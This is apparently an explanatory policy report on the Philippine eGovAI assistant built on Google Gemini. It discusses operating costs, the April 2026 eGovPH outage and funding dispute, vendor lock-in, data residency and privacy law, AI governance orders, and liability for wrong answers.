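Google recommends Flash-Lite for translation and simple tasks in large volumes. A sensible system might use it for most questions and send only difficult ones to a more expensive model.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions, and would be five times as high if people asked 100 questions a year. Searching the web through Google instead of DICT's own documents would add about $2.8 million, which is more than the middle model would cost, so DICT has both financial and accuracy reasons to maintain a good collection of official pages.

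Automation would also raise the cost, because an agent may have to call the model at every step. If a tenth of the 200 million requests became transactions with ten calls each, the number of calls would rise to 380 million and the model cost would nearly double. Checking each answer with a second call, as GOV.UK Chat does, would raise the cost further.

₱132 million is only about 5 percent of the ₱2.7 billion that DICT wants for its e-government work in 2027, and the model is probably not the most expensive part of running eGovPH. But eGovAI is free for users, so DICT bears the cost of every additional question. Popularity had already caused that kind of trouble in April.

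### The April outage

GMA News reported that DICT put the app under maintenance on 13 April 2026 to upgrade its servers. Users had been unable to log in or create accounts. Chi's *DICT shuts down 12 gov't digital systems* (2026) reports that the outage lasted nearly five hours on one day and six on the next. Manila Bulletin's *User surge* (2026) quotes Almirol describing almost two days of intermittent service. These accounts could both be right if the app kept failing and recovering between the worst periods.

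Almirol said high demand, not a cyberattack, had slowed eGovPH. Mobile wallets and government agencies had launched services on the platform at the same time. Agencies were also using the digital National ID to verify people who qualified for aid while fuel prices were high, according to GMA News' *Why eGovPH services temporarily bogged down amid high demand*.

One cloud service hosted the app, the digital ID, the identity checks, the local government platform and eGovAI, so a rush to verify identities could also slow down a permit application or a chat. YugaTech reported that the chatbot went offline because of technical problems. This was probably part of the same outage.

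DICT kept services running by using backup capacity it had reserved for disaster recovery, according to the Daily Tribune's *DICT seeks bigger budget as eGovPH use surges* (2026). That was reasonable in an emergency, but it left less capacity for recovering from a disaster had one followed.

Gemini would not have prevented the outage. Google's data centres may be able to handle millions of questions, but people can't use the assistant if they can't log in to eGovPH. An agent would be more vulnerable to outages than a chatbot that only answers questions, because it also needs the identity check and the agency's records to be available at each step.

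### The dispute over the money

At a Senate hearing on 29 April, Senator Bam Aquino pressed Almirol on whether DICT had switched off the 12 systems because it couldn't pay for cloud space. "Yes, that is the reality," Almirol replied. Aquino called this "unacceptable" and "insane", since the budget department had funds available.

DICT's more upbeat written statement the next day blamed "an unexpected surge in user activity" and presented the incident as a sign of growing public reliance on digital services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT says eGovPH disruption due to surge in users* (2026). Both explanations can be true. The surge exhausted the servers, and DICT lacked the money to rent enough of them.

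Almirol gave two explanations for the shortage. The first was that DICT was paying other agencies' bills. Its cloud hosted about 3,000 servers, and 95 percent of them ran other agencies' systems, which would leave about 150 for DICT's own systems. DICT wanted agencies to take over their own subscriptions.

The second was that the budget department had not released about ₱500 million that Congress allocated in the 2025 budget for a separate digital National ID system, partly because DICT had missed its target for spending the money it already had. This is Almirol's account in PhilSTAR Life's *DICT cites lack of funding for cloud server space* (2026). The budget department does not appear to have given its own publicly.

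DICT's spending record gives some support to the budget department's caution. Chi cites an analysis by a congressional research office that found DICT left ₱5.84 billion, or about 38 percent, of its 2023 budget unspent. That was an improvement on 2022, when it failed to commit about 64 percent. This underspending is odd for an agency that says it cannot pay for servers, though money budgeted for one purpose cannot always be spent on another.

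Tirso Raymond Gutierrez, Almirol's former chief of staff, blamed internal conflict for eGovPH's problems. In Newsbytes.PH's *Ex-DICT exec alleges budget constraints, internal conflict behind eGovPH issues* (2026), Gutierrez alleges that the e-government programme was given nothing from the 2025 budget for new and expanded projects, while other DICT divisions were given money, to put pressure on Almirol. Gutierrez also said that approved cloud funding never arrived. Gutierrez was close to events but also to Almirol, and DICT had not responded to the specific allegations by mid-May.

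After the outage, DICT had two requests pending with the budget department, one for ₱500 million and one for ₱700 million. It is unclear whether either succeeded.

DICT asked for much more for 2027: ₱2.7 billion. *Upgrade of eGovPH app to cost P2.7 billion* (Rosales, 2026) describes the whole amount as the cost of upgrading the app, but Almirol gave a more detailed breakdown in July. Only ₱800 million was for the app itself, and the other ₱1.9 billion was for cloud hosting, cybersecurity, programmers' pay and connecting agencies' systems.

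The E-Governance Act gives DICT other sources of money. The department can draw on a telecommunications fund that previously paid only for free Wi-Fi, and it can charge other agencies for work by its technical teams and keep the revenue. Charging agencies would also address Almirol's complaint about the 3,000 servers.

The 2027 funding was still not guaranteed. On 21 September, the day eGovAI launched, Newsbytes.PH's *House holds DICT budget over weak response to online harms* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had put DICT's budget on hold because lawmakers thought the department was too weak in dealing with large online platforms. Their objection was unrelated to eGovPH.

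### The case for relying on Google

The main advantage of using an existing model is speed. DICT can add one to its app within months, whereas training a competitive model would take specialists, huge amounts of text and far more computing power than the department has. Gutierrez said that good programmers did not want to join the eGov team because government salaries were low. This makes DICT unlikely to build a better model than Google's.

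Ukraine also chose Gemini for Diia.AI. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation said that Gemini allowed the assistant to process requests from millions of people without delay. The ministry was praising its own partner, but Diia.AI had three million users in a month, which gives some support to the claim about scale.

DICT could also use an open model, which anyone can download and run, such as one from AI Singapore. This would avoid Google's token prices and give DICT more control. But DICT, which ran out of servers in April, would have to provide the specialised servers itself, including enough for the busiest hour of the year. A smaller domestic system such as iTANONG, which runs on an agency's own computers, makes more sense for narrow tasks than for a national assistant.

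### The case against

Gemini prices can rise quickly. The price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on 1 December 2026, and the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on 1 January 2027. Google announced both increases in advance as the end of introductory offers, so customers could plan for them. Government budgets adjust slowly, however, and DICT submitted its 2027 request months before it could know which models it would use or what they would cost.

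Newer models are not always cheaper. Even after its price doubles, Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost less per output token than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs more than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. DICT can limit the cost by capping the length of answers and using cheaper models for easy questions. Google sets its prices in dollars, so a weaker peso would probably raise the cost.

**Lock-in** means that changing supplier is so expensive that a customer stays even when it would rather leave. The model is fairly easy to replace, because another company's model can read the same documents and answer the same questions. The instructions, tool calls and safety checks that developers have adjusted to Gemini are harder to move, and DICT would have to retest everything.

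Google Cloud says its platform also offers open models and models from other companies. That choice would help if Gemini became too expensive or fell behind, but DICT would still buy the replacement through Google.

The June agreement extends this concern beyond one chatbot. Google would supply the public's assistant, civil servants' AI tools and office software, and the system that monitors for cyberattacks. It also provides the infrastructure for the platform where agencies buy Google products. The government would find it harder to win a price dispute with a company that supplies all of these, though each choice may be reasonable by itself and one supplier's products often work well together.

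DICT has some protection against dependence on Google because its own staff built eGovPH and, according to Aguda, the September features. Nazareno reported that open-source developers are working on the new Gov.PH portal, and they could also reduce that dependence if they publish official information in a form any model can use. The best precaution would be to keep the documents, agency connections and test questions outside Google's products, and to run the tests occasionally on a second model. If that model did nearly as well, DICT could credibly threaten to leave Google.

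Foreign control is the hardest objection to answer. The government spends about ₱12 billion a year on cloud services and stores 90 percent of its data abroad, mainly in Singapore. DICT and legislators agreed in September 2025 that this was a potential national security risk, according to the Inquirer's *Prioritize DICT in 2026 budget*. In June 2026, DICT expanded its partnership with an American cloud company.

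The risk depends partly on who can read the data, which is a matter of contracts and law, and partly on who can stop the service. Google could withdraw a model or change its terms, and the US government could restrict exports. Neither seems likely for a friendly country's permit assistant, but the harm would be much greater if people relied on eGovAI for transactions and town halls had closed their counters. Keeping the ordinary forms and offices available would be an inexpensive way to limit that harm.

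### The infrastructure roadmap

On 8 September 2026, DICT launched an eight-year plan for AI infrastructure that calls for $34.4 billion in investment by 2033. DICT wrote the plan with the Asian Development Bank, and President Marcos approved it, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments* (2026). Gemma Baysic, a DICT official, said the Philippines aimed to be more than a consumer of AI technology (The Star, *AI masterplan unveiled*, 2026).

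The Philippines' AI infrastructure plan mainly covers data centres, electricity, connections and skills. It would expand the country's AI data-centre capacity from about 50 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts, according to MLex's *Philippines unveils $34.4bn AI infrastructure plan* (2026). That could allow the government to keep more of its data in the country and run open models there. The plan would not by itself give the Philippines its own model. Even if Google ran Gemini in a data centre near Manila, Google would still control the model and its price.

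The money is also far from certain. Inquirer's *PH sets $34-B plan to catch up in AI race* reports that $21 billion would come from private companies and $13.5 billion from public spending. The public share is about ₱830 billion, or more than ₱100 billion a year, while DICT's entire budget request for 2027 was ₱18 billion. Other departments would presumably pay for much of the public share, especially the electricity, but the gap is very large.

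The law firm White & Case attributes the slow growth of Philippine data centres to expensive electricity, doubts about the grid's reliability, little renewable energy and weak incentives for private investors. New data centres will take years to build even if the government fixes these problems, and eGovPH needs more server capacity before then.

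## Personal data, the law and responsibility for mistakes

Users may mention an illness, a debt or a lost document when they ask eGovAI a question, and the Gemini model that answers normally runs on Google's computers. Under Philippine law, DICT stays responsible for that data after passing it to a supplier. The law gives much less protection to someone who loses money because the assistant's answer was wrong.

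### What happens to a question

Suppose a woman asks, "My husband is on dialysis and lost his job in May. Does PhilHealth still cover him?" She has disclosed her husband's medical condition and job loss, and he may never have opened the app. If she asks aloud, the app also has to handle a recording of her voice. Release notes from DICT eGovernment, the app's listed developer, describe improvements to eGovAI's speech-to-text feature, so the assistant already accepts speech.

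DICT does not appear to have published a description of eGovAI's data flows. A system of this kind typically works as follows.

| Stage | Personal data | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Typed or spoken words, uploaded documents | eGovPH |
| Fetching | The parts of an agency's record that the software requests | The agency, then eGovPH |
| Answering | The question, earlier messages and anything the software adds from the record | Google |
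| Afterwards | Chat history and technical logs | eGovPH, and possibly Google |

The woman's login should open only her own records, so the assistant can explain the general rule but should not look up her husband's contributions. If he asks from his own account, the software can request his record from PhilHealth. Sending the whole record to Gemini would be easy for the developers, but it would give Google his address and membership number, which the model doesn't need. The software could instead send only the date of his last contribution, or display that date without involving the model.

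Filters can remove some details before a question leaves the app, such as membership numbers, which have a recognisable pattern. A statement like "my husband is on dialysis" has no such pattern, and the model may need that fact to give a useful answer. Removing names doesn't always hide who someone is, because a description such as "the only dentist in Lezo" can still identify them.

### Storage and training

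An assistant has to keep a conversation for at least a few minutes to answer follow-up questions. DICT may keep it much longer so that users can reread old answers and developers can investigate errors. Such an archive would be another exception to Almirol's claim that DICT stores no personal data.

Google may also keep questions temporarily, for instance to speed up repeated requests or investigate abuse. Whether it may train models on them depends on the service DICT uses. Google Cloud's standard terms bar Google from training its models on a customer's data without permission, unlike the terms of its free developer tier. A government partner of Google Cloud would presumably be on the standard terms, but it is unclear which service the September features use.

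DICT could also use the conversations itself to test eGovAI. Questions that eGovAI answered badly would be better test material than questions developers invent. But developers would have to remove the personal details first, and users should know that someone may read what they typed.

According to eGovPH's release notes, an update moved the app's privacy notice from the account settings to the main Account page. Users can check the notice to see whether it covers how long conversations are kept, whether Google receives them, and whether they are used for training or testing.

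In its *Privacy Notice* for Start-Up, a different service that promotes young companies to government agencies, DICT promises to collect only the information that the platform needs. That promise is easy to keep with a form because the developer chooses the fields, but chat users decide what to disclose and often explain their whole situation to get a better answer. Leaving out names and ID numbers is sensible unless the assistant is filling in a form that requires them.

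### Where the government may store data

The government stores most of its data abroad. *Executive Order No. 119*, which President Marcos signed in July 2026, sets storage rules according to how sensitive the data is. It updates a 1964 classification system designed for paper records.

| Class of data | Where agencies may store it |
|---|---|
| Top Secret | In the Philippines or a place under its jurisdiction, such as an embassy |
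| Confidential | The same, unless an oversight committee approves storage or processing abroad in advance |
| Restricted | On a secure cloud platform, with encryption and other protections |
| Everything else | On a secure cloud platform in any country, with the same protections |

The order also has a Secret class, but the published storage rules leave it out, probably by mistake.

A question about health insurance could involve Confidential data, although the order reserves every class except the one in the last row for national security. The order's definition of Confidential includes information whose disclosure would cause "unwarranted injury to an individual", which could describe a list of dialysis patients. If PhilHealth classified such a list as Confidential, the committee would have to approve any use of it on Google's servers abroad. Another agency might classify similar records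 differently, because each agency classifies its own data and the order also forbids overclassification. eGovAI would then have to follow different storage rules within one conversation.

DICT co-chairs the oversight committee with the National Security Council, so it would help decide on its own requests. The National Privacy Commission, the country's data protection regulator, is an ordinary member.

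The order only encourages local governments to adopt its rules. However, it covers data that a national agency processes, so a town's permit record probably falls under it once the record passes through DICT's app.

None of this is likely to change eGovAI soon, because agencies have three years to comply fully and may keep using their existing cloud services in the meantime. The committee's detailed guidelines were due within 120 days of 14 July 2026, or by 11 November, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The Philippine Government Establishes a New Government Data Classification and Residency Framework* (2026). It is unclear whether the committee met that deadline.

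The council, which lobbies for American companies in Southeast Asia, had campaigned since 2023 against stricter rules on keeping data in the country, and says the order reflects many of its principles. Aguda, then the DICT secretary, presented the order as a way to strengthen data protection and make the Philippines "investment-ready", according to PTV News' *PBBM modernizes outdated gov’t data classification framework*. A practical argument for the order's flexibility is that the country has little AI computing capacity of its own, so a rule that kept all government data at home could have prevented eGovPH from using Gemini.

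In Newsbytes.PH's *New EO sets gov’t data residency rules* (2026), the lawyer Russell Stanley Geronimo warned that the data residency order doesn't necessarily protect data held by American cloud companies from lawful demands by foreign authorities. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can require American providers to hand over data they control even when it is stored in another country. Moving eGovAI's data to a Google data centre near Manila would therefore not remove the risk. Encryption helps protect stored files if the government holds the keys, but a model generally has to process questions in readable form. Google sells a version of Gemini that customers can run in their own data centres, but DICT lacks the servers for it.

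### What the privacy laws require

The Data Privacy Act of 2012 distinguishes between a controller, which decides how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The *Implementing Rules and Regulations of the E-Governance Act* (2026) use the same distinction. By these definitions, DICT is probably the controller of what people type into eGovAI, Google is a processor, and PhilHealth is the controller of its members' records. If Google used the questions for its own purposes, it could become a controller too.

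A controller remains accountable for data it sends to a processor, including one abroad. Executive Order 119 repeats this for government data and requires protection comparable to the Act's. So if Google's systems leaked the dialysis question, DICT could not answer a complaint simply by blaming Google.

The Act requires controllers to have a lawful reason for using personal data, tell people what it is for, collect no more than necessary and keep it no longer than necessary. It has stricter rules for sensitive information, which includes health data, tax returns, licences and government-issued ID numbers. Most of the records an assistant for public services would fetch fall into this category. An agency must require a supplier to register its processing system with the privacy commission if their contract may give the supplier access to sensitive information about 1,000 or more people.

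In December 2024 the commission issued guidance on applying the Act to AI. It expects controllers to explain what data an AI system uses, what it produces and how people can dispute the result. They should also assess the risks before using the system and make sure a person can step in when an automated decision could seriously affect someone. These expectations matter most for eGovAI if it begins to sort or reject applications. An assistant that explains an agency's rules makes no formal decision, but a wrong explanation can have much the same effect as a rejection if it leads someone to give up on applying.

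The E-Governance Act of 2025 adds duties for DICT as the lead agency. Its implementing rules require DICT to make sure that e-government programmes comply with privacy law and to seek the commission's help when necessary. Before DICT publishes its E-Government Master Plan, it must also carry out a privacy impact assessment, which examines how the proposed systems that process personal data could harm people's privacy. If the plan includes eGovAI, a summary of that assessment would be the best public answer to most questions about the assistant's data.

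The rules define "privacy by default" as processing only the data necessary for each specific purpose. Sending Gemini a whole PhilHealth record to answer a question about one date would be hard to justify under that definition.

But the same rules include a "once-only" principle, under which people give the government information once and agencies share it. This would make an agent convenient, because it could fill in a form without asking for the same address again. However, one account could then lead to records at many agencies, so a successful prompt injection, or a thief with an unlocked phone, could do more damage. The two principles are compatible only if the software limits each request to the fields that the task needs.

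### Rules written for AI

The most relevant rule for eGovAI is a joint circular that DICT and the Civil Service Commission issued on 9 June 2026. It sets governance, accountability and data protection requirements for government agencies that develop or use AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Philippines launches responsible AI governance framework* (2026). Agencies are also expected to make sure outside suppliers meet the same standards. DICT therefore knew of this expectation when it announced its expanded partnership with Google Cloud 13 days later.

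The circular came long after DICT published a draft of similar principles in April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published DICT draft memorandum on the principles and guidelines*. The final version is based on principles, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But this makes violations harder to prove, because a principle such as accountability doesn't set a limit on errors such as wrong deadlines.

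Executive Order 131, which Marcos signed on 12 November 2026, is broader. It adopts a national AI governance framework that covers ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and enabling resources. It creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports to the president, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council* (2026). The executive secretary chairs the council and the planning secretary is vice chair.

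The council will coordinate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI initiatives, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026). eGovAI is clearly one of these initiatives. DICT writes many of the rules for its own assistant, so it helps that neither of the council's two leaders runs eGovAI.

Claire Castro, the palace spokesperson, said the order aims to make sure that AI use is responsible, safe and ethical, with enough protection to keep the public's trust (Docot (2026), in *Castro*). The order's effect on eGovAI will depend on what the council asks DICT to do. The council could start modestly by requiring DICT to publish accuracy figures. If it treats filing forms as riskier than answering questions, it could also demand test results before DICT extends the automation.

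Marcos signed the framework more than seven weeks after DICT launched the new features in September, too late to shape the launch. That month it was still waiting for his final approval, according to the Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming*. In April, planning officials had said the draft covered an AI system's whole life, from defining the problem to retiring the system, according to tfa.ph's *Governance framework on AI soon out* (2026). Testing and monitoring are the stages the framework could still affect.

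An executive order can direct the government's own departments, but new rights to compensation would normally need a law. Congress has at least one AI bill before it. House Bill 57, pending since July 2025, would create a national AI code and a Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems, according to Policy Observatory's *An Act Instituting the National Artificial Intelligence Code of the Philippines* (2025). The bureau would be part of DICT, which seems a poor place for it if it has to judge eGovAI.

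The courts have stricter rules for their own use of AI. Daily Guardian's *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules* reports that AI tools may never be the sole basis for a ruling. People who use AI in judicial work must disclose the tool, its version, what they used it for and how closely people oversaw it. DICT could follow the same rule by naming the version of Gemini behind eGovAI's translations.

### When the assistant gives a wrong deadline

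Suppose a stall owner in Manolo Fortich asks eGovAI in early January when to renew a business permit. The assistant gives the deadline as 30 January, but it is actually 20 January, and the owner files on the 28th. National law lets a town add a surcharge of up to 25 percent to a late tax and charge interest of up to 2 percent a month on the total. On a tax of ₱10,000, the owner could owe a ₱2,500 surcharge plus ₱250 in interest for the first month.

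Responsibility depends partly on what went wrong.

| Cause | What would show it | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The town's page had the wrong date | An old copy of the page | The town |
| The software used another town's page | The passages it retrieved | DICT |
| The model or translator changed a correct date | The passage next to the answer | DICT, by testing and checking answers, and Google, by improving the model |
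| The owner misread the answer | The saved answer | The owner |

The owner can't see most of this evidence. A screenshot shows what the assistant answered but not why, and a town official may suspect it is fake. DICT's logs could settle the matter if they still exist. With a 30-day limit on keeping logs, the record of a question asked on 5 January would disappear on 4 February, possibly before the owner's dispute with the town ends.

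This conflicts with privacy, because the longer DICT keeps conversations, the more it can leak. As a compromise, DICT could keep the answer, its date and the passages it was based on for a year under a reference number, and delete the rest of the conversation sooner. The owner could then show the number to the town, which could check it with DICT.

The cheapest remedy is to ask the town treasurer to cancel the surcharge. But the treasurer may not have the power, and Philippine courts have generally held that mistakes by government agents don't prevent the government from collecting taxes. The town can also fairly argue that its own page was right and that a national department gave the wrong date. The owner can also report the error to the app's support team, which may prevent it from affecting other people but won't cancel the surcharge.

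Suing DICT would be difficult. The constitution does not let people sue the State without its consent. The Civil Code allows claims against public servants who neglect their duties without good reason, but officials are generally not personally liable for their official acts unless they acted in bad faith, with malice or with gross negligence. A single wrong date probably doesn't meet that standard. The owner would have a better case if DICT had known for months that eGovAI was giving wrong deadlines and had done nothing. Even then, legal fees would soon exceed ₱2,750.

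The penalties in Executive Order 119 don't necessarily cover an assistant's mistakes either. Officials who break the order can face disciplinary action, but its rules are about how they classify, store and protect data, and an assistant can give a wrong deadline without breaking any of them.

The owner would find it even harder to claim against Google, because they have no contract with Google for eGovAI. A negligence claim would have to show that Google did something wrong that caused the loss. Google could reply that DICT chose the documents, wrote the instructions and decided to offer the service. DICT might have a claim against Google under their contract, but any money would go to DICT.

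The privacy commission can act only if the case involves personal data. The Data Privacy Act gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by inaccurate personal information. The expiry date of a person's driving licence is personal information, so the Act might apply if eGovAI misread that date from a record and the person paid a fine as a result. It would not cover the same loss caused by an error about a town's general deadline, because that deadline is not personal information.

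DICT could also argue that the owner should have checked the assistant's answer. The terms of GOV.UK Chat make users responsible for checking, and a similar term would strengthen DICT's position. The argument is reasonable when the assistant shows the official page next to its answer, but weaker if that page is in English and the owner used the assistant because they read only Cebuano.

The outcome can be very different for a private company, as in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A passenger relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about claiming a discount after a death in the family. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, even though another page on its website had the correct rule. The decision doesn't bind Philippine courts, and Air Canada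 had no state immunity, but the tribunal's reasoning is sensible because an organisation that offers a chatbot to the public should answer for what the chatbot tells them.

The government could adopt that principle without waiting for a court. Towns could agree to cancel late penalties for anyone with a verified eGovAI answer that gave the wrong deadline. This would cost little if errors are rare, and if they are common, the cost would give DICT a good reason to fix them.

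### How much to leave to the machine

Eight days before eGovAI launched, Lopez (2026) reported in *DEPDev chief warns against blind reliance on AI in gov’t* that Arsenio Balisacan, the planning secretary, had urged agencies in a speech to keep humans in charge when they use AI. "Our task, therefore, is not to surrender judgment to automation," Balisacan said. He said AI could help agencies process information and spot problems but could also repeat or amplify errors in its training data, and that officials had to be able to examine the basis of its results.

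Balisacan was talking about AI that helps officials monitor public programmes, and this advice is harder to follow in a public chatbot. An official can check an AI summary before acting on it, but nobody at DICT could read every chatbot answer before a user sees it. Human oversight of eGovAI therefore has to mean testing answers in advance, reviewing samples afterwards and giving people someone to contact when an answer looks wrong. For transactions, it can also mean approval by the user and review by the agency. The planning secretary is now vice chair of the AI council, which can ask for these measures.

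Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, has a more basic objection. Its *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, published in May 2026, argues that the public can't see how AI models in public services store and process data, whether a government builds or buys them. The group wants a higher standard of privacy for essential services. It also compares public investment in AI to past support for oil and tobacco companies, though that comparison doesn't help much with a permit assistant. Its worry that governments are becoming customers and business partners of the companies they should regulate fits DICT well, because DICT buys from Google, builds on Gemini and helps write the rules that both it and Google have to follow.

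The article's examples are mostly British and European. In one dispute over wording, officials at DSIT call their work with AI companies "collaboration" and avoid the term "procurement", saying they intend to develop the tools further and not just use them off the shelf. DICT and Google also announced a "partnership". The word is harmless if the public can still see what the government pays and what the supplier may do with the data.

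The British government answered part of the objection by publishing how GOV.UK Chat works. DICT could do the same for eGovAI without asking Google to reveal anything about Gemini.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now has a working group of government officials on AI agents. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an article by the group, describes a shift from systems that answer questions to systems that pursue a goal. A person sets the goal and the limits but does not direct each step. The group's members, who are giving their own views and not official OECD policy, think that agents could bring real value to public services, but that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for keeping it safe.

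By that description, an assistant that stops for approval before each important step is only partly an agent, which is a good reason to keep the approvals at first. Responsibility for a false declaration is much easier to establish if the owner saw and approved the exact form than if the owner typed "renew everything" and the software did the rest.

In June 2026, Estonia's government announced a plan to give AI agents digital identities so that it can track their decisions. The plan is thought to be the world's first, according to Aldane in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*.

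When an app like eGovPH acts for someone after a single login, the agency's system may record only that the user submitted a form, so any error in the form looks like the user's own. If the agent had a separate identity, the agency could record which version of eGovAI submitted the form, for which user, and when that user approved it. Investigators could then find every other form that version submitted.

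Giving an AI agent its own identity would not explain why it made a mistake or decide who has to pay. An agent has no money to pay a surcharge, so the law would still have to hold a person or an organisation responsible. The Philippines already has the National ID for people and a data exchange that connects agencies, so it could try identities for AI agents too. Every government agency could start by recording whether a person or eGovAI filled in each application.
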